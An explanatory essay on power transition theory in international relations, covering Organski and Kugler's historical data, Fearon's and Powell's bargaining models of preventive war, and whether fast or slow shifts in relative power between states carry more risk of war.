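# The speed of power shifts and the risk of war during power transitions

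## What is a power transition, and what does it mean for one to be fast?

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches, and may overtake, a stronger one. Political scientists have studied such periods as a cause of war since 1958, when A. F. K. Organski argued in his textbook *World Politics* that the largest wars are most likely during them. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the argument on historical data in *The War Ledger* (1980). The research that grew out of these books is called power transition theory. In this theory, the dominant state is the strongest state in an international order, and the challenger is the rising state able to contest its position.

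Most people now encounter power transition theory in arguments about China and the United States. The theory often comes with a narrower claim, that a challenger who catches up quickly is more dangerous than one who takes decades. If that is true, it matters beyond China, because new technology, including AI, might shift power between states in years instead of generations. But the claim is hard to test, because writers mean different things by "fast" and measure power in different ways.

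### Why states overtake one another

Organski started from the uneven spread of industry. In *Power Transition*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote in the 1960s, he divided a country's development into three stages. A country in the stage of "potential power" has a subsistence economy, little capital and a weak government. Even a huge population gives it prospects more than present influence. During "transitional growth" it industrialises. Output and population rise, the central government tightens its control, nationalism is often strong, and the country gains power relative to both the poorer states it leaves behind and the richer ones ahead. At "power maturity" it keeps growing, but more slowly, and so loses ground to countries still in transitional growth.

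Organski's phrase "power transition" originally meant a single country's passage through industrialisation. Later writers mostly use it for the result, when two countries change places in relative power or come close to doing so.

Organski argued that power would not necessarily have shifted between countries if they had all industrialised at the same time and speed. Instead, England industrialised first, the rest of the West followed slowly, and much of the world had barely begun when he was writing. He compared the result to a race in which one runner after another breaks into a brief sprint.

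Rapid growth alone does not start a war; the rising state must also be dissatisfied with the international order. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, other great powers just below and weaker states beneath them. The dominant state builds an international order that suits itself and its friends, including rules of trade, diplomacy and war and a settled distribution of benefits. Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War* (2015) gives the example of international organisations, where the dominant state and its allies hold disproportionate voting power. A country that grows strong after others have shared out the benefits may find its portion too small. It asks for more, those who profit from the existing order refuse, and the challenger eventually has the means to try force, which a weak state with the same grievance lacks.

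Balance-of-power theorists hold that peace is safest when rival states or alliances are roughly equal, because none can expect to win a war. Organski argued nearly the reverse, that peace is safest when the dominant state and its allies have a huge lead, and that it is endangered as that lead shrinks toward equality.

It is not entirely clear how strongly Organski meant this. In the 1968 edition of *World Politics* he wrote that one could almost say "the rise of such a challenger guarantees a major war". Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, quotes this line before naming two shifts that stayed relatively peaceful, the British–American and the Soviet–American. But Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that Organski foresaw China's rise as early as 1958 and was cautious about predicting a great-power war from it. Rauch complains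 that commentators on China routinely drop the theory's most important condition, that the rising state is dissatisfied with the existing order. Without that dissatisfaction, it has an opportunity to fight but no particular reason to.

Organski also thought the pattern was temporary. He applied it only to the period from about 1750 to perhaps 2050, when every country would have industrialised. He guessed that automation might give mature states "a further burst of power" and so prolong their lead, before it finally destroyed the nation-state. The dominant state can also gain power quickly, so a fast power shift may widen the gap instead of closing it.

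### Twenty cases, and an argument about timing

Kugler and Organski summarised the basic historical result in a 1989 review chapter in the *Handbook of War Studies*. They sorted cases of rivalry between leading states by whether the two sides were at parity and whether one was overtaking the other. Parity means rough equality of power, which researchers often take to mean that the weaker state has at least 80 percent of the stronger state's capabilities.

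| Relation between the two states | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| One side preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

In these figures, major wars occurred in half of the cases where one state overtook another, and in none of the cases of preponderance or of parity without overtaking.

With only twenty cases, moving a single war changes the result a lot. If five wars fell at random among the twenty cases, all five would land in the overtaking group about 1.6 percent of the time. If one of the five were in another row instead, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be about 15 percent. The cases are also not independent, because a general war sets several pairs of great powers fighting at once. And what makes a war "major" may have little to do with the pair in question. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim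 and Morrow, 1992) notes that big wars have historically begun as small ones. The First World War, for example, started with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia and grew as other powers joined. In Kim and Morrow's view, power transitions cause the small wars, and some of these then spread for other reasons.

The table also has no column for speed, so an overtaking that took ten years counts the same as one that took fifty.

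Researchers also disagree about when in a transition wars start. Organski wrote in an encyclopedia entry that challengers started major wars as they approached equal power but before they reached it. When he and Kugler analysed the data for *The War Ledger*, they found that the wars came after the challenger had overtaken its rival. William Thompson then reanalysed the question and concluded, as Organski had in the entry, that war came before the overtaking.

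Whether war comes before or after parity bears on who is likely to have started it and why. A challenger that expects to be stronger next year has good reason to wait, especially if it is rising fast, so an attack by the challenger before parity is puzzling. Rauch takes the theory to imply that rising states, not being suicidal, will wait until at least parity. The dominant state has the opposite incentive, since each year of delay makes a later war harder to win. A war started by a state that expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now is called a preventive war. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), drawing on the political scientist Jack Levy, argues that the theory leaves out many of these wars because it usually focuses on those the rising state starts. If wars do come before parity, preventive war is one natural explanation, and the speed of the challenger's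 rise then matters a great deal because it determines how long the dominant state has before it loses its advantage.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as a state's capabilities. Kim and Morrow found that they had to include support from allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so the challenger may overtake the dominant state later than national figures alone suggest. A war that appears to follow the overtaking could turn out to precede it once allies are counted.

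DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the power transition research programme by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a programme keeps generating new testable predictions or only patches up old ones. They found it progressive in general, but saw signs of degeneration in its work on the timing of wars, who starts them and the causal mechanism, all of which an argument about speed needs.

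In a recent article on the politics of threat assessment, Duan gives three reasons why a dominant state with much to lose by waiting may still not act while its lead is large. It is hard to tell which rising state will become a challenger, partly because a rising state may accommodate the stronger one to avoid early hostility. A dominant state may also manage its relations with secondary states badly because it takes its position for granted. And a third country can sometimes draw hostility away from the riser. The first reason is probably the most relevant to speed, since a quick rise leaves less time to work out what the riser wants.

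### Measuring power

Judging how fast power shifts requires a measure of power, and researchers mostly use one of two. The simpler is national output, as gross national product (GNP) or gross domestic product (GDP). It suits Organski's emphasis on industrialisation and can be estimated far into the past. Fogg cites work by Woosang Kim that uses GNP to trace power transitions among great powers back to the 1600s.

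The alternative is the Composite Index of National Capabilities (CINC) from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on wars and states. CINC is the average of a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, troops and military spending.

$$\text{CINC} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\text{state's total}_i}{\text{world total}_i}$$

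The choice between CINC and national output can change how fast a transition appears to be. Take a state with a tenth of the world total in all six CINC components, and so a score of 0.10. If it doubles its share of world military spending in a crisis while its other five shares stay the same, its score rises to about 0.117, a gain of one sixth, perhaps within a year or two. Its output may have hardly changed. CINC can also lead readers to reverse cause and effect. If a state arms because it expects war, its score will rise shortly before the war begins, and that rise may be mistaken for a cause of the war. National output avoids much of this problem but misses real military change.

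Later power transition theorists added a third approach. According to a summary from the University of Hawaii, *Power Transitions* (2000), by Ronald Tammen, Kugler and several colleagues, treats power as a combination of population, productivity and political capacity, meaning a government's coherence and stability. Population changes most slowly and political capacity most quickly. So a country whose government suddenly became better at taxing and organising its people could rise much faster than its population and productivity growth alone would allow.

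A country can also become the most powerful by measured output before it uses that power. Organski and Kugler observed that the United States kept its distance from European politics, then the centre of world politics, long after it had formally reached the top position. Rauch calls this a power transition only in a broader sense, since the United States did not yet try to lead. How fast the American rise was depends on whether one measures it up to when the country took the lead in output or up to when it began to act on that lead.

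Most modern statistical work on war uses the dyad-year as its unit, meaning one pair of states observed in one year. Fogg built a data set of more than 571,000 dyad-years, covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, with power measured using CINC. For each dyad-year, a researcher can record how equal in power the two states are, how quickly the balance is changing and whether a war began. This gives far more observations than twenty cases, but wars are still rare, and most pairs of states (Fogg's example is Nicaragua and Madagascar) have little to fight about.

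### What Organski wrote about speed

Speed was part of the theory from early on, though in a loose form. In the encyclopedia entry, Organski wrote that how much a country's rise upsets the international community depends largely on the country's size and "the speed with which it industrializes". He blamed "sudden sprints" for repeatedly upsetting the distribution of power and disturbing the peace. In a similar passage of *The War Ledger*, quoted in Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, Organski and Kugler wrote that the "manner and speed of national growth" change the resources available to states. A large gain, they argued, then frightens other states into trying to reverse it by war, or tempts the gaining state to make its advantage permanent by force.

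These remarks are weaker than the claim that a fast rise is more likely to end in war than a slow rise of the same size. Organski mentioned size and speed together in the entry, which makes sense because a tiny country that industrialises very quickly does not displace any of the leading powers. He also did not separate a high rate of growth from a sudden one, and the runners in his analogy both run fast and speed up suddenly.

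### Four things that "fast" can mean

Suppose three challengers each start with 60 percent of the dominant state's power and reach 80 percent, the usual threshold for parity, within twenty years. The first gains one percentage point a year. The second gains nothing for nine years, gains all 20 points in the tenth, perhaps from a new weapon or by absorbing a neighbour, and then gains nothing more. The third gains half a point a year for ten years, then one and a half points a year for the next ten.

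| Challenger's path | Average gain per year | Largest gain in one year | Years spent at parity by year 20 | Does the rate change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 1 point | 1 point | 0 | No |
| Single jump | 1 point | 20 points | 10 | Yes, abruptly and briefly |
| Late acceleration | 1 point | 1.5 points | 0 | Yes, at year 10 |

The gap closes at the same average rate in all three, so anyone who calls one faster than the others must be referring to a different quantity.

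By speed, most people mean the rate at which the gap closes. Leaders in the dominant state can use this rate to estimate roughly how long they have before the gap closes. Fogg's hypothesis is based on this kind of speed and holds that a quick change creates a closing window of opportunity, a sense of crisis and hurried decisions.

The size of a single step also matters, because an agreement that suits both sides this year has to survive next year's balance of power, and a jump of 20 points strains it far more than a change of one point. This strain is the root of the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. A shift that is slow on average can still include one very large step.

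Two states also spend less time near parity when the closing rate is higher. If the challenger's power relative to the dominant state's grows by 1 percent a year, it takes about 45 years to go from 80 percent of the dominant state's level to 125 percent, the point at which the old leader falls below 80 percent of the new one. At 5 percent a year, it takes about nine years. Fogg recognized that this counts against his own hypothesis, because a slow transition keeps two states at parity for longer and so gives them more opportunities to fight. Yearly risk is the chance of war in a given year of a transition, while total risk is the chance of war at any point in it. A study of dyad-years estimates yearly risk. A fast transition could have a higher yearly risk but a lower total risk because it ends sooner.

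The time spent near parity deserves this attention only if parity is special, and Kim and Morrow doubted that it is. They argued that a predictable shift should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of the declining state's capabilities. Henripin likewise studies power shifts in general, whether or not the challenger ever overtakes the declining state. If they are right, researchers should not start timing a transition when the challenger reaches 80 percent.

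Finally, the rate itself can change. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, by Goldstein, describes a theory that Charles Doran and Wes Parsons (1980) built around this idea. They fitted curves to the share of total capability that each of nine great powers held between 1815 and 1975, and found that the shares roughly followed S-shaped (logistic) paths up and down. They focused on turning points, where a state's share peaks or bottoms out, and inflection points, where an accelerating rise or decline begins to slow. They argued that old expectations fail at these moments and governments are most likely to misperceive or overreact. They examined 77 cases in which a major power started a war and found that wars begun in these critical periods were more likely to become extensive, and that inflection points were more dangerous than turning points.

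Goldstein was "somewhat skeptical" because he found ad hoc elements in the method. The result is also hard to use in an argument about speed, because on a logistic curve a rising state's share grows fastest at the inflection point, which is also when the trend breaks. If wars do cluster there, the cause could be the high speed or the failed expectation, and fitted curves of this kind cannot show which.

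## Why would a fast shift lead states to fight?

Organski thought a state's sudden rise could frighten others into war. But two governments that both see a power shift coming could instead negotiate an agreement on how to handle it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such agreements. Much of the later formal work on power shifts builds on his answer.

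### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon imagined two states dividing $100. They keep whatever split they agree on. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both would rather accept any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 than fight. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range.

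Changing the odds of victory shifts the range of settlements that both states prefer to war, but does not eliminate it. If one state has a 90 percent chance of winning, war is worth $70 to it and minus $10 to the other, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger state more than $70. Neither parity nor a change in relative power can explain a war by itself, because the two sides could settle on terms that reflect the new balance. An explanation has to show what stops them from reaching such terms or keeping to them.

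Fearon gave two main answers, private information and the commitment problem. A state may know things about its own forces or resolve that it cannot credibly reveal, because a weak state also gains by claiming to be strong. Fearon also allowed that a prize might be impossible to divide, though he thought states could usually get around this with money or with concessions on other issues. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem too. Two states could award an indivisible territory by a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both would save the cost of fighting, but nothing would make the loser hand over the territory.

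### How a coming shift breaks the bargain

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The winner would take the remaining 80 every year. Today the declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 64 a year to it and 16 a year to the rising state. Any permanent split that gives the declining state between 64 and 84 a year leaves both better off than war would.

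Now suppose that next year the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 30 percent and stay there. From then on the rising state can expect 56 a year from a war, so it will not accept less in peace, and the declining state can keep at most 44. Today the rising state would gladly promise the declining state 70 a year for ever, since an attack now would leave the rising state with an expected 16 a year. But next year the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise, and no court or police force can make it do so.

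The rising state can still pay something up front, but the most it can hand over this year is everything, which is 100. That is 36 more than the declining state expects from war, and it comes only once. In every later year the declining state gets at least 20 less than the 64 it could have had by fighting now. Unless it cares little about the future, it attacks. (With these numbers, it attacks if it values next year's benefits at more than about 64 percent of this year's.)

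In this account, the two states agree about the odds of winning, understand each other's aims, and do not want war for its own sake. Fearon concluded that a declining state attacks more because it fears the peace it will have to accept later than because it fears a later attack. His example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great leverage over the price of oil, but it would not then have invaded the United States.

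Fearon also applied the argument to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thought such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He did not conclude that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thought the fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war.

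The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain no leverage from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But both sides know that next year the declining state will prefer giving way to fighting. The rising state may be able to avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, rather than just promising not to use them.

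### How large a shift makes war unavoidable

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) worked out a general condition under which bargaining must break down, and his 2006 article applied it to several causes of war. He assumed full information, meaning each side knows the other's strength and aims and how the balance will change.

Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning a war now. In the next period, this chance rises to *p* + Δ and stays there. The benefits in each period add up to 1, and war permanently destroys a share *d* of them. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state places on the next period compared with this one, so a patient state has a δ close to 1.

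If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and then enjoys 1 − *d* in every period. Added up over all future periods, with each one counting for δ times the one before, this is worth

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{1-\delta}$$

If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in this period. From the next period on, the rising state can secure (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) by fighting, and the declining state can have at most what remains. Peace is therefore worth at most

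$$1+\frac{\delta\,[1-(p+\Delta)(1-d)]}{1-\delta}$$

The declining state fights if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

$$(1-d)\,[(1-p)+\delta(p+\Delta)]>1$$

The left side adds what the declining state can secure by fighting now to what the rising state can secure by fighting one period later. The right side is everything there is to divide. When the two claims add up to more than the whole, no split can satisfy both. For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition reduces to

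$$\Delta>\frac{d}{1-d}$$

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the threshold for Δ is 0.25. When the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in one period, Δ is 0.5 and war is unavoidable. If it falls only to 0.6, Δ is 0.2 and a deal can hold. In the earlier example, the declining state could then keep up to 68 a year in peace, compared with 64 from fighting.

The threshold rises steeply with the destructiveness of war.

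| Share of benefits that war destroys | One-period shift above which patient states must fight |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.05 |
| 10 percent | 0.11 |
| 20 percent | 0.25 |
| One third | 0.50 |
| Half or more | No shift is large enough |

A shift that would not lead to war between states that expect fighting to be ruinous can therefore do so between states that expect to lose little by it. The exact threshold depends on how the model treats the costs of war. In the version Powell discussed in 2004, each side bears a cost whether it wins or loses, and the threshold is the sum of the two costs. If they totaled a fifth of the benefits, the threshold would be 0.20 instead of 0.25.

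### What counts as one period

Powell's condition compares two consecutive periods, so whether it is met depends heavily on how long a period lasts. In the model, a period is the time between one chance to attack or change the deal and the next. In practice, this is roughly the time states need to prepare a strike, or to negotiate new terms and carry them out.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.3 over five years. If the two states could act only once in five years, the whole fall of 0.5 would count as one step, and with a fifth of the benefits at risk they would have to fight. If they can act once a year, each step is 0.1, which is too small to force a war on its own. The slower pace helps because the rising state can give up a year's benefits in every year of the shift, whereas it can do so only once before a sudden shift. But a long run of small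 steps can still lead to war, as *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) showed.

Shorter periods do not reduce a change that happens all at once. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, calls such changes step-level increases. His examples include the trans-Siberian railway, whose completion Japan feared in 1904 because it would let Russia send far more force to East Asia, and Czechoslovakia's 1955 arms sale to Egypt, which alarmed Israel. The clearest case is acquiring nuclear weapons, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to stop rivals from doing so.

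All of these changes were visible in advance, and the argument depends on this. A state that learns of a rival's new weapon only after the rival can use it has already lost the chance to fight at better odds. On this account, the dangerous shift is therefore one that happens quickly but takes long enough to prepare that the other side can see it coming.

### How hard the rising state bargains

In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so after the shift it can keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the shift exceeds his threshold, even these generous terms cannot prevent a war. A smaller shift may still cause one if the terms are less favorable to the declining state.

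Fearon let the rising state make the demands. It then leaves the declining state only what a war would have brought, costs included. In his model the declining state attacks when

$$\delta p_2-p_1>c(1-\delta)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, which it pays once. For very patient states the right side is close to zero, so nearly any lasting rise is enough.

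How fast power must shift to cause war depends on which state keeps the savings from peace. For example, a declining state might have an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and value next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's. If the declining state keeps all the savings, its chance of winning has to fall by more than about 27 percentage points in a year before it must attack. If the rising state keeps them all, a fall of 2.4 points is enough. In the second case, the destruction hardly deters the declining state, because the peace terms it would get later are as poor as if the destruction had happened anyway.

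Fearon and Powell made different assumptions about who would take the savings from avoiding war. Speed matters under either assumption, but the speed that counts as dangerous differs by a factor of more than ten. Between real states, who takes the savings presumably depends on factors such as domestic politics and how much the rising state values good relations, and a declining state has to guess.

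### Can economic growth be fast enough?

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power quickly enough to cause war in this way, though he noted that it is very hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. A rough calculation supports his doubt. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power. A challenger gaining 5 percent a year spends nine years or so near parity, and over that time its chance of winning rises from 0.44 to 0.56, or a little over 0.01 a year. With one-year periods and patient states, that pace would meet Powell's condition for war only if fighting destroyed about 1 percent of the benefits or less. If war destroyed a fifth of the benefits, the chance of winning near parity would have to rise by about 0.04 a year to cause war, even if the rising state drove the hardest possible bargain.

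The same economic catch-up would move the odds of victory much faster if a small edge in power decided wars. Van Evera (2018) argues in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that when conquest is easy, states can turn a small advantage in forces into large gains of territory. But under ordinary assumptions, Powell's result applies better to shifts caused by new weapons, completed railways and collapsing alliances than to one economy outgrowing another.

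Powell's 2004 article also looked beyond war between states. In Fearon's model of civil war, rebels fight a temporarily weak government because it will probably be strong again soon and take back whatever it has conceded. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and party politics, and thought the direct evidence was strongest for legislatures, where one election can turn a majority into a minority. He cited Rui de Figueiredo's finding that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single spending items, when their own hold on power was weak. This supports the general logic, but a party that expects to lose the next election has a much clearer idea of what is coming than a government watching a foreign rival.

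### Shifts that states bring about themselves

Bargaining can itself shift power. When states negotiate over territory that is a source of military strength, each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon showed in later work that the conceding state still will not fight, provided that small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, and at each step the other side does no better by fighting.

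War becomes possible when a single concession abruptly shifts the odds of victory, as giving up a mountain pass or river crossing might. Powell showed that if war destroys a lasting share of the benefits, fighting is certain only when the jump exceeds the same threshold as before, *d*/(1 − *d*). He considered jumps that large less plausible than small ones. Fearon suggested that Finland may have faced something like this in 1939, when it refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

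The fastest shifts in power occur when striking first raises a state's chance of winning. A state that chooses to bargain then gives its rival an opportunity to strike, and the odds move against it within days. Under Powell's condition, if the states are patient and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, war is unavoidable once a state's chance of winning is more than 0.25 higher when it strikes first than when its rival does.

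Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would attack however they settled their disputes. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. Israel in 1967 is a similar case. According to Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999), Israeli leaders believed that the first blow would be decisive, yet they waited three weeks and spent one of those weeks seeking American approval. Fearon argued more modestly that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make every other obstacle to agreement more dangerous.

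### Fear of decline and closing windows

The leaders in Powell's model know exactly how far and how fast power will shift. Real leaders have to guess, and several political scientists have argued that speed affects how they do so. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, proposed that a state's motive for preventive war depends on four expectations:

- how quickly its military position will decline
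- how inferior it will be in the end
- how likely a later war is
- how likely it is to win a war now at an acceptable cost

The expected rate of decline is only one of Levy's four factors. A state that expects to fall behind quickly, but only by a little and to a friendly rival, has little reason to attack. Levy also drew on psychological experiments in which people gave more weight to losses than to equal gains. This would make leaders more willing to gamble to keep a position than to gain one.

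In his 2011 article, Levy wrote only that speed "might also be important". One of his two reasons was that leaders do not know where a rival's rise will end, so they treat its speed as a clue to whether the rival will overtake them and by how much. On this argument, a leader who knew the final balance could ignore speed. The clue can also mislead. Doran and Parsons fitted S-shaped paths to the great powers, and leaders who extend the trend from the steepest point of such a path will overestimate their rival's future power.

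Levy's other reason is that a fast shift may leave a state in relative decline with no response except military action. Building up its forces, finding allies, reviving its economy and coming to terms with its rival all take years. This argument holds even if the end point is certain, and it explains why two shifts of the same size but different speeds might have different results. How convincing it is depends on whether the slower measures would have worked. Levy suspected that great powers are reluctant to rely on allies for their long-term security.

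Van Evera's version centres on "windows", periods in which a state holds an advantage that it is about to lose. He argues that a closing window tempts the declining state to attack and makes the rising state's promises less credible, much as in Fearon's model. He adds that a state that wants to settle a dispute before its power wanes cuts diplomacy short. The two sides may then run out of time to reach an available agreement, as Van Evera thinks happened between Britain and France in 1755 and in Europe in 1914. Or one side may not have time to make its resolve clear, so that the other underestimates it, as Germany underestimated Britain in 1914.

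Having to negotiate quickly can cause a war even if both states would keep any deal they made, because they may not learn enough about each other in time to reach one. This is Fearon's private-information problem with a deadline. More time to negotiate would help, unlike in a pure commitment problem, where both sides already know everything relevant.

More time does not always make peace more likely, though. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, when its leaders did not know how much would satisfy Hitler and made larger and larger concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more confident that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. Learning more about their rival made war more likely, and less time for diplomacy might not have led to a worse outcome.

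Van Evera counted nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false beliefs about them, though the count relies on his own reading of each case. He thinks real windows are rare but leaders often imagine them, and he quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war amounts to suicide from fear of death. If he is right, the speed that matters is the speed leaders perceive, which may have little to do with the speed measured by any index of power. Levy, also sceptical, could think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

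### Who attacks

In the bargaining models, the declining state attacks before the shift. The rising state wants only to get through the dangerous period unharmed, and would offer almost anything to do so.

For perfectly patient states, only the size of the fall matters, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.2 is as dangerous as one from 0.9 to 0.6. For less patient states, the starting point also matters. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a state whose chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.6 must fight, while one whose chance drops from 0.5 to 0.2 need not. This fits Levy's observation that weaker states rarely start preventive wars, to which he treated Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as the important exception. He also suggested that this pattern has an upper limit, since a state with overwhelming superiority over a small but growing rival faces no immediate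 threat and can wait.

The state that wants the war may not be the one that attacks first. Levy writes that in 1914 German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried about how Britain would react and whether the Social Democrats at home would vote to fund anything but a defensive war. A data set that records who attacked first can therefore miss a preventive motive.

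If the danger comes from first-strike advantages or hurried diplomacy, either side may start the war. Each side may even believe it is the one in decline. Levy suggests that this happened before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when France feared a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about reforms to the French army.

A rising state may also have reasons to attack. In Van Evera's notes, which draw on Robert Gilpin, rising states come to believe that their new power entitles them to higher status and a wider sphere of influence, and their demands for these bring them into conflict with others. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue that a strong state that fears a weaker one's economic growth may impose constraints to hold it back. If these are severe enough, the weaker state may fight to escape them, even though it is rising and would probably lose. Levy accepted that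 a rapid rise may make the challenger more inclined to fight, but thought this mattered less than the effect on the state it was catching up with.

None of this explains very well why a rising Russia was confrontational towards Germany in 1914, when it could have waited until its military reforms were complete. Levy offers several possible answers, including that one side misjudged how the balance was changing, that the two governments were looking at different components of military power, and that domestic politics outweighed strategy.

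## Why might a slow shift be as dangerous, or more so?

A fast shift may put leaders under more pressure, but it ends sooner. If two states take twenty years to change places instead of seven, they have thirteen more years of border incidents, arms programmes and quarrels over allies to get through while neither is clearly stronger.

### More years near parity

Alsharabati argued on these grounds in *Dynamics of War Initiation* (1997) that slow transitions make war more likely. Fogg, who reports the argument, found little else written on the subject.

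The argument that a slow shift is dangerous holds only if parity is dangerous in itself. Fogg cites William Reed's 2003 argument that states find it hardest to judge each other's capability and will when they are nearly equal. If one side has four times the other's forces, a misjudgment of 10 percent hardly changes anyone's view of who would win. Between near-equals, the same misjudgment can lead both sides to expect victory.

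Suppose a challenger's power grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the dominant state's. It then takes about 20 years to go from 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's power. If its power grows 6 points a year faster, it takes about 7 years. Suppose also that every year in this band carries a 2 percent risk of war, whatever the speed. With a yearly risk *h* and *T* years in the band, the total risk is

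$$1-(1-h)^{T}$$

This comes to about 33 percent for the slow transition and 13 percent for the fast one. The fast transition is as dangerous overall only if its yearly risk is about 5.6 percent, or 2.8 times as high. The same calculation for other speeds gives these figures:

| Growth gap | Years between 80 and 120 percent | Total risk if yearly risk is 2 percent | Yearly risk needed for a total of 33 percent |
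|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41 | 56 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 2 points | 20 | 33 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 4 points | 10 | 18 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 6 points | 7 | 13 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 10 points | 4 | 8 percent | 9.6 percent |

Doubling the speed of a transition roughly halves the time at risk, so a faster transition is more dangerous overall only if the yearly risk of war rises more than in proportion to the speed. Fogg expected the effect of speed to be strong enough, because a state that sees its window closing quickly mobilises, buys arms and moves troops to the border, and its rival responds in kind. But greater tension during fast transitions does not establish this on its own, since a transition that is three times as fast must be about three times as dangerous per year to carry the same overall risk.

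Taken literally, the assumption of a constant yearly risk oddly implies that a dominant state that cared only about avoiding war, and could not stop its rival's rise, should help the rival through the band as quickly as possible.

### Yearly risk and total risk

The same history can seem to support either side, depending on whether one measures yearly or total risk. Kugler and Tammen, in *Regional Challenge*, forecast that China would overtake the United States within thirty to fifty years. They used growth estimates of 5.5 percent a year for China until 2015 and 3.5 percent for developed countries, a gap of 2 points. They considered the choice between slow and rapid growth assumptions "less important than the essential trend". They also expected conflict in about half of the cases where one state overtakes another in a well-ordered hierarchy, meaning one with a clearly preponderant leader.

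Suppose that half of all overtakings ended in war, however long they took. The yearly risk would then be about 3.4 percent in a 20-year transition and 9.4 percent in a 7-year one. A researcher comparing dyad-years would correctly find that the yearly risk was nearly three times as high in the faster transition, but slowing a transition down would not reduce its overall chance of ending in war.

A government deciding how many troops to keep on alert this year needs to know the yearly risk. To judge whether a particular overtaking would be better fast or slow, one needs the total risk over the same period in both cases. In the example, the fast transition leaves 13 of the 20 years after the challenger has passed 120 percent, and those years still carry some risk. If that risk is 0.5 percent a year, the total for the fast transition rises from 13 to 19 percent, still well below the 33 percent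 for the slow one. If it is 2 percent a year, the same as inside the band, speed makes no difference.

The argument therefore depends on how much more dangerous parity is than preponderance. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that researchers do not agree on which is more likely to trigger militarised disputes. Kim and Morrow, who doubted that parity is especially dangerous, also found no effect of growth rates on war in their statistical analysis.

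Kugler and Organski's table of twenty cases provides slight evidence against the exposure argument. None of the six pairs that stayed at parity without an overtaking fought a major war, although they should have been in danger if time at parity raised the risk. But six cases are too few to settle much. If each pair had spent 20 years at parity with a 2 percent yearly risk of war, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that all six stayed peaceful.

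The yearly risk of war may also fall during a long transition. If states misjudge each other most at parity, they may learn to judge each other better through years of crises and negotiations. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The total risk is then about 16 percent for the slow transition and 10 percent for the fast one. The slow transition is still more dangerous, but by much less than if the yearly risk stayed constant.

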